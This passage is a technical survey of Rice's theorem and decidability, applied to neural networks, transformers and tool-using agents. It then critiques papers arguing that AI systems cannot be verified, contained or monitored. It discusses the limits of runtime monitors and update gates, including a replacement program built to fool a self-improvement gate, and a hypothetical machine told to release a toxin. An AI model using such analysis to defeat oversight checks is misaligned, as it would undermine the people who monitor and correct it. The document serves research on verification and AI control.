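The proof that constructs `misjudged` depends more directly on what the language can do. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* lists three things the proof requires a program to be able to do: run either of two given programs, choose between them, and use its own index. Every language with an acceptable numbering allows all three.

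### Friedberg's numbering

A language can have a program for every partial computable function and still lack an acceptable numbering. In *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration* (1958), Friedberg constructed a list that contains every partial computable function exactly once. We can treat the list as a programming language in which each position is a program. This language even has an interpreter, since an algorithm can run the function at position e on any input x.

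No two programs in this language compute the same function, so every set of programs is extensional. Program 0 computes the empty function, so it is the only program that never stops on any input. We can therefore decide whether a program has this property by checking whether its index is 0. The property is nontrivial and extensional, so Rice's theorem fails for this language.

Friedberg starts from an ordinary list of programs, with its repetitions, and runs the programs in stages. Each entry in the new list copies the input-output pairs of one program. If that program looks like a repetition of an earlier one, Friedberg stops copying, and the entry keeps the finitely many pairs it already has. If two entries hold the same pairs, Friedberg adds a new pair to one of them. Friedberg then proves that every function ends up in exactly one entry.

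This language lacks the compiler g. If an algorithm could translate every Turing machine into the language, we could decide whether a machine ever stops by checking whether its translation is program 0. The wrapper has an index in Friedberg's list, but no algorithm can find it from a and i. Kleene's recursion theorem also fails, because for f(n) = n + 1 it would require two consecutive programs to compute the same function, and no two in the list do.

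This language would be impractical to program in. A programmer couldn't add even a comment or a delay, because that would produce a second program for the same function, and the language allows only one.

### Programs that always stop

Suppose that every program in the language stops on every input, as in a language for primitive recursive functions, where every loop has a preset limit. The language has no program for the empty function, so it cannot have an acceptable numbering. Rice's theorem as stated fails for this language, because the property "returns 1 on input 0" is nontrivial and extensional, but we can decide it by running the program on input 0.

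"Returns 1 on every input" is still undecidable. For any program a and input i, we can write:

```
r(t):
    run a on i for t steps
    if a has stopped:
        return 0
    return 1
```

The program `r` always stops, even if `a` does not. It returns 1 on every input if and only if `a` runs forever on `i`, so a verifier for this property would decide the halting problem. If we change the last line to `return t * t`, the same argument shows that whether a program squares its input is undecidable. Since `r` needs only loops with a limit, both results hold for the language of primitive recursive functions.

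Requiring programs to stop makes some questions easier. If a program always stops but does not return 1 on every input, we can confirm this by trying inputs until one gives a different output. If a program may run forever, this search can fail, because the program might never stop on the inputs where it doesn't return 1.

A verifier for such a language generally has to be written in a stronger one. For example, we decided "returns 1 on input 0" by running the program in an interpreter, and such a language cannot contain its own interpreter. *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem*, by Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, describes a weak language in which some programs run forever and halting is decidable, but not by any program in that language.

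### Rice's result for sets of outputs

Rice's Theorem 8 is the earlier result that nontrivial properties of a program's set of outputs stay undecidable for programs that always stop. It does not conflict with the example of "returns 1 on input 0", because that is not a property of the set of outputs. A program that returns 1 on input 0 and 0 elsewhere has the output set {0, 1}, and so does a program that returns 1 on input 5 and 0 elsewhere. The theorem covers only properties that both programs have or both lack.

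To see why these properties stay undecidable, suppose that V gives correct verdicts on all programs that always stop. Take any program n that gives at least one output, though it may run forever on some inputs. We can run n on its inputs in stages until we find an output v, and then write:

```
m(x):
    decode x as a pair (z, y)
    run program n on z for y steps
    if it has stopped:
        return its output
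    return v
```

This program always stops and has the same set of outputs as n, so V(m) is also the correct verdict on n. For every program that gives an output, we could therefore confirm the property if it holds and its negation if it doesn't. As in Rice's proof for partial functions, the set of all natural numbers would then have to both have the property and lack it, which is impossible.

The theorem needs a small correction so that "nontrivial" means the property holds for some *nonempty* set of outputs and fails for another nonempty set. A program that always stops has at least one output, so a verifier for "has no outputs" can always answer "no".

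In Rice's version, m itself searches for v, so it contains an unbounded loop. Rice then uses a theorem by Barkley Rosser to extend the result to primitive recursive functions. If we find v before writing m, as above, m is already primitive recursive.

One such property is "has exactly one output value". According to *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016), deciding this property for primitive recursive functions is as hard as recognising programs that run forever. We can confirm a "no" by finding two different outputs, but no algorithm can confirm every "yes". For partial computable functions, no algorithm can confirm every "no" either, because a program may also have no outputs. The paper also shows that deciding whether a primitive recursive function returns every natural number is harder still, and again neither answer is semi-decidable.

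### What the text adds to the outputs

A verifier can read a program's text as well as run it. For programs that always stop, whether reading the text helps depends on whether we want to decide a property or only confirm it, as Hoyrup explains in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*.

For programs in a general-purpose language that stop on every input, Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield (1957) and, separately, Ceitin (1962) proved that an algorithm can decide a property of a program's function from the program's text only if an algorithm can also decide it from the function's outputs alone. An algorithm that sees only outputs must decide after finitely many of them, so it can decide whether a program returns 1 on input 0 but not whether it returns 1 on every input.

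A program's text can help to confirm a property, as Friedberg showed in 1958. Hoyrup's version of the example uses compressible numbers, where a number n is compressible if some program with fewer than log₂ n bits prints it. The property is "returns 0 on every input, or the first input with a different output is compressible". Someone who sees only outputs can't confirm this property while every output so far is 0, because the first different output might come at an incompressible number.

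Suppose instead that we have the program p, which is ℓ bits long. We can turn p into a program of ℓ + c bits that prints the first input on which p does not return 0, where c is a fixed overhead. We run p on all inputs up to 2^(ℓ+c). If it returns only zeros, any first nonzero output must come at some n larger than 2^(ℓ+c). This n is compressible because ℓ + c is less than log₂ n, so we can confirm the property after finitely many runs. If we find a nonzero output, we can search for a short program that prints the input that produced it.

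A program's text can also help to decide a property in languages where every program stops. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) characterises all the decidable properties for such languages. The result applies to primitive recursive functions, functions computable in polynomial time, and functions that a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove total. *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (Hoyrup, 2016) covers the same subject.

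Here is a decidable property of the new kind:

> For every n, some program with index at most n + 10 gives the same first n outputs.

Suppose we want to check program 1000. When n is 990 or more, program 1000 itself has a small enough index (at most n + 10). For each smaller n, we run programs 0 to n + 10 on the first n inputs and compare their outputs with those of program 1000. All of these runs stop, so we always get an answer.

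The outputs alone would not be enough. Whatever the first n outputs are, the next one could be a number that none of the programs 0 to n + 11 returns on that input, and then the property fails. The index 1000 rules this out for large n because it limits how complicated the function can be.

Hoyrup replaces n + 10 with any computable limit h(n) that never decreases and grows without bound. A condition then consists of a list of required first outputs and a limit h. Hoyrup proves that a property is semi-decidable if and only if an algorithm can list such conditions so that a function has the property exactly when it meets at least one of them. The property is decidable if its negation is also semi-decidable. The only useful information the text adds to the outputs is therefore an upper bound on the index of the simplest program for the function.

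### Bounded inputs and bounded memory

If a program always stops and takes only inputs of L bits, we can run it on all 2^L inputs and write down the results. If its outputs also have a maximum length, only finitely many tables of results are possible, so every property of the function is decidable, including "returns 1 on every input".

The time needed to try every input grows quickly with input length. At a billion inputs per second, trying all 64-bit inputs takes about 585 years. A ten-character message at 8 bits per character has 80 bits, and trying all such messages would take about 38 million years.

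Bounding the inputs does not remove undecidability if programs can run forever. For example, "stops on input 0" is undecidable even though it concerns a single input. But if a machine's memory is limited to M bits, including the record of which instruction comes next, the machine has at most 2^M states. We can then decide whether it stops by counting its steps, because a machine still running after 2^M steps has repeated a state and will never stop. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states, so counting steps is impractical even for tiny machines. Useful verifiers have to reason about many inputs or states at once, as in the proof that `square` squares its input.

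### Feedforward and recurrent networks

The simplest neural networks are feedforward networks, which make a single pass from a fixed number of inputs to a fixed number of outputs. Many of them use ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with 0. Suppose we ask whether the output of such a network ever exceeds 10 when the inputs are rational numbers between 0 and 1. This question is decidable, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. Each unit either returns 0 or passes on its sum, so n units have at most 2^n combinations of these two states. Within each combination the output is a linear function of the inputs, and linear programming can find its maximum.

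With 300 units there can be about 2 × 10^90 combinations. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Checking that a given input violates the requirement is easy, but no known algorithm finds such an input in polynomial time for every network.

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each item. If the list has D numbers of k bits each, the network has at most 2^(kD) hidden states (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*). So we can decide whether the network accepts any sequence at all, of any length, by tracing which states it can reach. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, there are up to about 10^4816 states.

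Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for recurrent networks by using a model with unlimited memory. They proceed as follows:

1. An RNN machine has an unlimited row of registers, each of which is empty or holds a natural number of any size. A rational number takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. A vector consists of its length followed by its entries.
2. The machine has instructions for adding vectors, multiplying a vector by a matrix, and applying ReLU. It also has the instructions of a simple counter machine, which can set a register to 0, add 1, subtract 1, jump to another instruction, and halt.
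3. To translate an RNN machine into a Turing machine, we simulate its instructions one by one. This provides the compiler f.
4. To translate a Turing machine into an RNN machine, we first turn it into a counter machine, whose instructions the RNN machine already has. The RNN machine converts its input from a sequence of vectors to a number, runs the counter machine, and converts the result back. This provides the compiler g.

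The numbering of RNN machines is therefore acceptable, so every nontrivial extensional property of them is undecidable. But the translation in step 4 can be done without adding vectors, multiplying by a matrix or applying ReLU, so the theorem would still hold if we removed all the neural operations from the machine. The undecidability comes from the counters and unlimited registers, which an ordinary recurrent network does not have.

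Unlimited precision is another way to get unlimited memory. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Replacing x with (x + 1)/2 inserts a 1 right after the binary point, and replacing it with x/2 inserts a 0. Doubling x moves the first digit back in front of the point. One number can therefore store a stack of bits of any height, and two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head. A number with only 16 binary digits can store at most 16 bits.

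### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention assigns scores to the positions in the text, and each position takes in information mainly from those with high scores. To write a text, the model adds one token to the end and then processes the extended text again.

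One pass through a transformer always ends, but it cannot do some simple tasks. With hard attention, each position uses only the positions with the highest score. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) reports that no hard-attention transformer can determine in one pass whether brackets are correctly nested in texts of every length. The paper also cites a proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues that hard-attention transformers can decide every decidable language if the number of passes is unlimited. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later classified what transformers can do by how many passes they make.

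A model could simulate a Turing machine that uses N squares of its tape by writing out the whole tape after each step, with one token per square, and marking the head's position and the machine's state. Each new token depends only on the old tokens for the same square and its two neighbours, about N places back. A fixed table determines the new token from these, so the network can stay the same size for any N.

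But other resources must grow. The number of passes must be unlimited, because a computation can take any number of steps. The context, which is the text the model can read at once, must be long enough to hold the tape. The model must also be able to find the tokens N places back. If it does this by numbering the positions, the numbers need more digits of precision as the text gets longer.

Unlimited precision can make verification undecidable. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof of this by Marco Sälzer and colleagues for two common types of attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues themselves study a weaker model, which makes one pass over a text of any length and then accepts or rejects it. It uses unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one position. They prove that deciding whether such a network accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete.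 An algorithm can therefore decide it with memory exponential in the size of the network, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with that much memory. Deciding whether two of these networks accept the same texts is equally hard. Both results also hold when the numbers in the network have fixed precision.

The algorithm translates the network into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences using operators such as "since" and "until". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the network, and a known method can check whether some text satisfies it.

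The problem is hard because the shortest text that a small network accepts can be very long. For example, a network can accept only texts in which 4-bit numbers count from 0000 to 1111, each followed by a letter and the sign #. At each #, attention finds the previous # and checks that the number has increased by 1. With N-bit numbers, the text must contain 2^N numbers, but the network's size grows only polynomially with N.

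Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange many of these texts as rows of a grid. Attention can find, from any block, the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is in the same column of the previous row. The network can therefore check columns as well as rows, and each row can record one step of a Turing machine that uses exponentially many squares. If the machine counts in binary with 2^N digits, it takes at least 2^(2^N) steps. For N = 10, the shortest text that the network accepts has more than 10^308 rows.

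The problem becomes easier with a small change to attention, where each position can attend only to earlier text and takes the earliest position when scores tie. A position can then find the first block with a given number but not the latest one, so the network can no longer compare neighbouring rows in this way. This puts the problem in NEXP, a class that most complexity theorists believe is easier than EXPSPACE.

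These results are about the worst case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, lists the results for ReLU networks and hard-attention transformers together and notes that particular systems and properties can still be easy to verify.

### Fixed contexts and growing memories

A deployed language model has a fixed context length and fixed precision. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, keeps only the last 1,000 tokens, and always chooses the token with the highest score. Each context then determines the next token, and there are 10^5000 possible full contexts. If the model runs for more than 10^5000 steps after filling its context, it has repeated a context and will never stop. We can therefore decide whether it stops by counting its steps, as for any machine with limited memory. If the model picks tokens at random, we can decide whether it could ever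 write a given sentence by tracing which contexts can follow which. One algorithm can do this for models of every size, because it can read the limits from the model's description.

Agarwal claims undecidability only for transformers with the unlimited resources that Turing-completeness requires. For deployed models with a fixed context and finite precision, Agarwal relies instead on the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks.

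An agent that can store information outside its context may be able to simulate any Turing machine. Suppose a program calls a language model repeatedly, and the model can read and write files. A file can hold the Turing machine's tape, while the prompt holds the machine's rules and current state. At each step the model reads one symbol, finds the matching rule, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring square. A short context is enough, however long the tape becomes. We can even keep the same rules in the prompt for every program, by using those of a universal machine and putting the program to be simulated in the file.

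If the storage is unlimited and the model always follows the rules correctly, this gives us the compiler g. Rice's theorem then applies to agents that share this model and differ only in their starting files. An agent that can execute code can pass the program to an interpreter instead of following the rules itself.

An agent with a one-terabyte disk again has a finite number of states, so whether it stops is decidable, but the limit on the number of steps has about 2.4 trillion digits. If the agent can obtain more storage whenever it runs out, we cannot compute even this limit in advance, and a machine with unlimited memory is the more accurate model.

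## Claims that AI systems cannot be verified, checked condition by condition

Several papers use Rice's theorem or the halting problem to argue that nobody can verify an AI system. Such an argument needs either a nontrivial, extensional property or its own reduction. The systems must also be able to do what the wrapper programs do. Even then, the argument can rule out only a verifier that halts with the correct verdict on every system in the class.

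### Harm after halting

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, ask whether an algorithm could check that a superintelligent machine is harmless before anyone lets it act. They imagine a function `harm(R, D)` that always stops and correctly determines whether program R harms humans when it runs on input D, which represents the state of the world. To prove that no such function exists, they use this program:

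```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is its input, and `harm_humans` is a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. So `halt_harm` harms humans if and only if T halts on I, and `harm(halt_harm, (T, I))` would decide the halting problem.

This is the wrapper program with a harmful act in place of program b, and the theorem is correct. The proof does not rely on extensionality, because the reduction shows that harm occurs exactly when T stops. This holds only if simulating T is harmless. If electricity use counted as harm, a long run of T could be harmful even if T never stopped.

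Later in the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues summarise Rice's theorem as saying that any nontrivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. This omits the condition that the property be extensional. Having fewer than 100 states, for example, is a nontrivial property, but it is decidable. The omission doesn't affect their result about harm, which has its own proof. But they rely on Rice's theorem alone to argue that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, on the grounds that "display superintelligence" is also a nontrivial property. If superintelligence includes thinking faster than people, it is not extensional, and the theorem does not apply. If it depends only on outputs, the theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but we might still recognise a particular superintelligent machine.

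### From every program to one machine

The harm theorem covers all programs and inputs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine R, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to let R act on input D if and only if R will do no harm.

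This assumption is too weak to support a conclusion about one machine. Consider this program:

```
calculator(T, I):
    run T on I
    print the result
```

`calculator` can simulate any Turing machine T on any input I, and we can write it in a language that contains `harm_humans`. But it never calls `harm_humans`, so an algorithm that always answers "harmless" is right about it on every input. The argument also needs a computable way to turn any T and I into a situation where R does harm if and only if T stops on I.

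We could tell a perfectly obedient machine to run a Turing machine T on input I and to release a toxin if the run ever ends. No algorithm could decide, for every instruction, whether the obedient machine would do harm by following it. But a machine that refuses all instructions to release toxins can simulate Turing machines just as well.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that verification methods for restricted classes of programs cannot help with superintelligence, partly because superintelligent machines are written in Turing-complete languages. But we can write `double_a` in such a language too. The language determines which programs we can write, and a particular program may use very little of what the language can express.

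*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The objection is sound, although CSER's summary of Rice's theorem refers to "any particular property" and so omits the conditions of nontriviality and extensionality.

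CSER also responds to the assumption about simulating a universal machine, arguing that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable AI might not need to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose which programs to carry out for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle. Avoiding arbitrary subroutines isn't necessary for harmlessness, though, because `calculator` runs them and is still harmless.

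The busy beaver problem illustrates CSER's distinction. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to show how hard prediction can be, and mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. Researchers have since determined which five-state machines halt, as described earlier, but the general problem remains undecidable.

Agents that write and run code are now common, so an AI that runs arbitrary subroutines is no longer hypothetical. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers one fixed agent with a tool p. The agent is safe on input x if and only if p runs forever on x. The paper requires p to be "halting-complete", meaning that an algorithm can translate any program e into an input on which p stops if and only if e stops on input 0. Because of this translation, which Alfonseca and colleagues lack, no algorithm can decide on which inputs the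 agent is safe.

The paper then concludes that "any agent naturally inherits the halting problem of the tools it is using". That does not follow for agents in general. An agent that calls p and does nothing dangerous afterwards is safe on every input, however hard it is to predict whether p stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that the best we can do in practice is accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a verifier that abstains in difficult cases, as described earlier, need not make any errors.

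### Certificates of alignment

Agarwal asks whether we could know, even in principle, that an AI system is aligned. Agarwal notes that we accept a sorting algorithm because we can prove that it puts every list in order, but argues that no such proof is possible for alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. However, "sorts every list" is also a nontrivial, extensional property, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. We can prove that a particular sorting program is correct even though no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly, and the theorem gives no reason why alignment should be different.

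Agarwal's main theorem is about verifiers that are sound, meaning that they never certify a misaligned system, and complete, meaning that they never reject an aligned one. For Turing-complete models, Agarwal checks each condition of Rice's theorem. The alignment property is extensional by definition. It is nontrivial because a program that always returns 1 gets the highest alignment score and a program that always returns 0 gets the lowest. Agarwal assumes that the models include Turing-complete transformers, and does not prove that they can express every computation.

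Agarwal defines an AI system as a function with an output for every input, but Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever. As we saw earlier, the property "returns 1 on input 0" is nontrivial and extensional, but decidable for programs that always stop. To use Rice's theorem, Agarwal has to include models that never finish an answer and specify how to score them.

Agarwal claims more in the abstract than the theorem supports, writing that certification over unbounded inputs is impossible under standard assumptions. A remark in the body limits the claim to NP-hardness for deployed language models. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness makes verification slow in the worst case, but not impossible.

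Agarwal also states in the abstract that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and polynomial running time, but not all three. For Turing-complete models, no verifier can be both sound and complete, however long it runs, because it would decide an undecidable property. Agarwal's examples of sound and complete verifiers are solvers for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, and a procedure that tests every rational number between 0 and 1, which never finishes and so never gives a verdict.

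A second theorem is meant to show that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one that differs only on untested inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that returns 1 when its input is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06, so a verifier that tests no input in that interval cannot tell them apart.

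But the verifier could read θ. Under Agarwal's definition, it receives the system itself, and its time limit depends on the length of θ. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that the verifier sees only outputs.

One of Agarwal's experiments shows why this condition matters. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to return at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of possible inputs, then checked it with interval bound propagation. This method uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on the output over a whole region at once. It certified a region covering 49% of the square without individually testing the infinitely many inputs in that region.

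### Safety after self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks in the introduction whether an algorithm can decide if a fixed AI system has a fixed safety property. This is a single question, so either `answer_yes` or `answer_no` from the earlier section answers it correctly. The paper then defines a verifier as an algorithm that must judge an arbitrary program, which Rice's theorem rules out. But the corollary is again about a single system, "a Turing-complete AGI".

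The argument about finite hardware has the same problem. Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. But a designer may have only one safety requirement, and it may have a short proof that covers every finite structure.

The second half of the paper is about AI systems that rewrite themselves. An update is an algorithm that turns the text of any program into the text of another. For some updates, whether a program stays safe afterward is not an extensional property. Suppose the update replaces every + sign with *, and a program counts as safe if it returns only even numbers. `double_a` and `double_b` compute the same function and are both safe. After the update, `double_a` returns n * n, which is 9 on input 3, so it is no longer safe. `double_b` starts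 with total = 0 and repeatedly multiplies it by 2, so it always returns 0 and stays safe. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita deals with this by considering only updates that turn any two programs computing the same function into programs that still compute the same function as each other. Whether an update changes a program's safety status then depends only on the function the program computes. Two further conditions make this property nontrivial, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its safety status.

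This restriction excludes updates whose effect depends on how the program is written. But Gumbau Mezquita introduces self-improvement as a system inspecting and modifying its own source code, and the conclusion does not mention the restriction.

Gumbau Mezquita infers from this theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a program *known* to be safe will still be safe after the update. The paper's own example contradicts this. A program in the example is safe if it stops on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. No program is safe after this update, so the correct answer is always "no". The theorem still holds, because the programs whose status stays the same are the ones that were already unsafe, and no algorithm can recognise those. But the difficulty is entirely in deciding whether the program is safe before the update, which the corollary assumes is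 known.

For some other updates the corollary is true. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and the update works as follows:

```
updated(n):
    if n = 0 or n = 1:
        return old(1)
    return old(n) + 1
```

For any program `a` and input `i`, let `old` be the program that returns 0 on input 0 and, on every other input, runs `a` on `i` and then returns 0. `old` is safe, and it is still safe after the update if and only if `a` stops on `i`, so no algorithm can always tell whether a program stays safe after the update.

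Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose function eventually stops changing, but the same update provides a counterexample. If we start with a program that returns 0 on every input, then after t updates it returns 0 on inputs 0 and 1, and t on all others. Its function changes with every update, but we have just proved it is always safe.

According to another theorem in the paper, no tower of AIs supervising other AIs can certify lasting safety, because each supervisor would need certifying too. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, so it doesn't cover a fixed proof checker that people have verified once.

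Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, avoid the difficulty with text by fixing the current agent p and asking whether a proposed replacement q scores higher. If the score depends only on the function a program computes, "scores higher than p" is extensional. It is also nontrivial if some program scores higher than p. If p already has the highest score, a gate that rejects every update is correct.

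Their proof resembles the construction of `misjudged`. The replacement program runs the gate on its own code, then behaves like a low-scoring program if the gate accepts it and a high-scoring one if the gate rejects it. So no gate can always stop and accept exactly the improvements.

Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher, which receives a program that generates proposals and only has to return one improvement if there is one. For each searcher, they construct a list on which it fails. The first proposal scores low if the searcher picks it and high otherwise, and every other proposal is the current agent. They state each condition and show where the proof uses it, and they checked the main theorems in Lean.

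The paper goes slightly too far in presenting its result as a proof of a common informal belief, that any gate can be fooled by a proposer that knows how the gate works. A gate that accepts only replacements with a correct proof of improvement never accepts a worse agent, though it does reject some good ones.

### Monitors, filters and single answers

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies Rice's theorem to rules about what AI agents do, such as which databases they may change. McCann states the theorem correctly and counts a record of the program's actions as part of the program's output, which makes such rules extensional. So no tool can determine, for every program, whether the program will break a given nontrivial rule by examining its code.

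McCann also concludes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will break a rule. That is true if the monitor must predict the action before the program chooses it, since the program may run forever without acting. But a monitor can wait until the program requests an action and then check the request. If the rule is "send messages only to addresses on this list", the monitor only has to look up the address.

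A third conclusion, that no content filter can determine whether an arbitrary output violates a semantic constraint, does not follow from Rice's theorem, because the theorem is about programs and an output is a finite text. Whether a text contains a certain name, for example, is decidable. Judging whether a text is harmful may be hard, but that is because nobody has defined "harmful" precisely, as McCann acknowledges later in the paper. *Grading the Graders* (2026) applies Rice's theorem only to the behaviour of programs, and treats claims about the world and subjective judgements as hard to verify for other reasons.

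The "Necessity Theorem" in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) states that no computable function can replace a certain opaque reasoning component in every case. The proof considers a function f meant to replace it, and argues that no algorithm can verify that f "answers factual questions correctly" because this property is nontrivial and extensional. But f is a single function, so some algorithm gives the right verdict on it. Even if nobody could verify f, its answers could still be correct.

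The property may also fail the nontriviality condition, which requires that some program answer every factual question correctly. If the questions include whether each program halts, no program can do this, including a language model, and the property is trivial.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with an environment. It proves a lemma that every agent in its model corresponds to a partial computable function, and concludes that the theorem applies. The lemma is not enough, because the proof needs a way to translate every program into an agent. For example, agents that always stop also correspond to partial computable functions, but we can decide whether such an agent returns 1 on input 0 by running it. The paper's conclusion is still correct if its model includes an agent for every program.

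*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as its example of an undecidable property. (An API is an interface through which a program uses another service.) The paper correctly adds that no analysis can be sound and complete for such properties "over arbitrary programs". It then says that the gap between what governance systems promise and what they can prove is a mathematical consequence. But there may be no such gap for a particular agent, for example if its code contains no calls to other services.

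### Building an aligned system

Großmann relies on several of these results. The title asserts that alignment is not solvable, and the abstract repeats this for any concrete definition of alignment. In the section on verification, however, Großmann notes that the results are about the worst case and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

Großmann also describes the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues as being about deciding at runtime whether an *action* will cause harm. The theorem is instead about a program and its input before the program runs. A monitor that checks a proposed action, like McCann's monitors, has a different task.

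Even a correct statement of Rice's theorem would not show that alignment is unsolvable, because verifying arbitrary systems is different from building one. No algorithm can recognise every program that squares its input, but we wrote `square` and proved that it squares its input. The claim in the title therefore has to rest on Großmann's arguments that do not depend on computability, such as that training uses imperfect substitutes for what people want, and that rare failures add up over millions of uses.

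### Claims that keep to their conditions

Some recent papers state an impossibility result without applying it to any individual system. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves Rice's theorem for records of actions and applies it only to policies that treat programs with the same records alike. It also states that an algorithm can run any harmful program and confirm that it is harmful, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe program.

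*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) treats the AI as the verifier, not as the system being verified. It proves that, for any nontrivial semantic property of programs, an AI that is accurate and trusted at verifying the property cannot be a human-level reasoner at that task. This result limits what AI verifiers can do but leaves open whether we can verify a particular AI.

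Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. Any approval or rejection must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform a forbidden action", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation but not every safe program. For confidentiality, it cannot confirm every case on either side. Suppose a program receives a secret bit h, which is 0 or 1, and must publish the same thing in both cases. From any program a and input i, we can write two programs:

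```
u(h):
    run a on i
    publish h

v(h):
    if h = 1:
        run a on i
    publish 0
```

If a runs forever on i, `u` never publishes anything, so it keeps the secret, while `v` publishes 0 when h is 0 and nothing when h is 1, so it leaks the secret. If a stops on i, `u` leaks the secret and `v` keeps it. An algorithm that could confirm every program that keeps the secret could therefore use `u` to confirm every case of a program running forever. An algorithm that could confirm every leak could do the same with `v`. No algorithm can confirm every case of a program running forever, so neither of these algorithms exists.

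According to Pérez-Acle, the theorems apply to a real system if the agent's programs can carry out any computation and run for as long as they need, the rule is about observable behaviour, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict. Pérez-Acle also states that the theorems do not show that deployed agents fail or how likely harm is.

To measure how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs of this size are very different from AI agents, but the results fit CSER's view that hard cases rarely arise by accident. An adversary can still build them on purpose, the same way `misjudged` is built.

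### The papers and their conditions

The table below covers four often-discussed arguments and other papers, mostly from 2025 and 2026, found by searching for uses of Rice's theorem in AI verification. Such searches favour papers that name the theorem and miss those that use it without naming it, so the table does not measure how often papers drop a condition. "None" refers only to the arguments discussed above.

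| Paper | Conditions stated | Dropped in the theorem | Dropped in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs and inputs; a harmful routine; a harmless simulation | None for harm; extensionality in the summary of Rice's theorem | All programs: the extra assumption does not cover one machine |
| *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* | One agent, all inputs; a halting-complete tool | None | That the agent becomes unsafe when the tool stops |
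| Agarwal | Extensional, nontrivial; Turing-complete models | That models may run forever; in the second theorem, that the verifier sees only outputs | Unlimited resources; all systems |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Nontrivial; all programs; updates that depend only on the function | None | All programs; the restriction on updates |
| Moser and colleagues | Extensional score; a better program exists; the gate always stops | None | That the gate must accept every improvement |
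| McCann | Extensional, nontrivial; Turing-complete language | None | That the verdict is about a program, before it acts |
| *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* | Extensional, nontrivial | All programs: the proof is about one function | The difference between unverified and incorrect |
| *The Relativity of AGI* | Nontrivial, semantic | That every program has a corresponding agent | The same condition |
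| *Intent-Driven Computing* | Nontrivial, semantic; Turing-complete language; all programs | None | All programs |
| Großmann | Nontrivial; expressive programs; worst case | Extensionality, in the summary of earlier results | Worst case; the difference between verifying and building |
| *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* | Extensional for records of actions; all programs | None | None |
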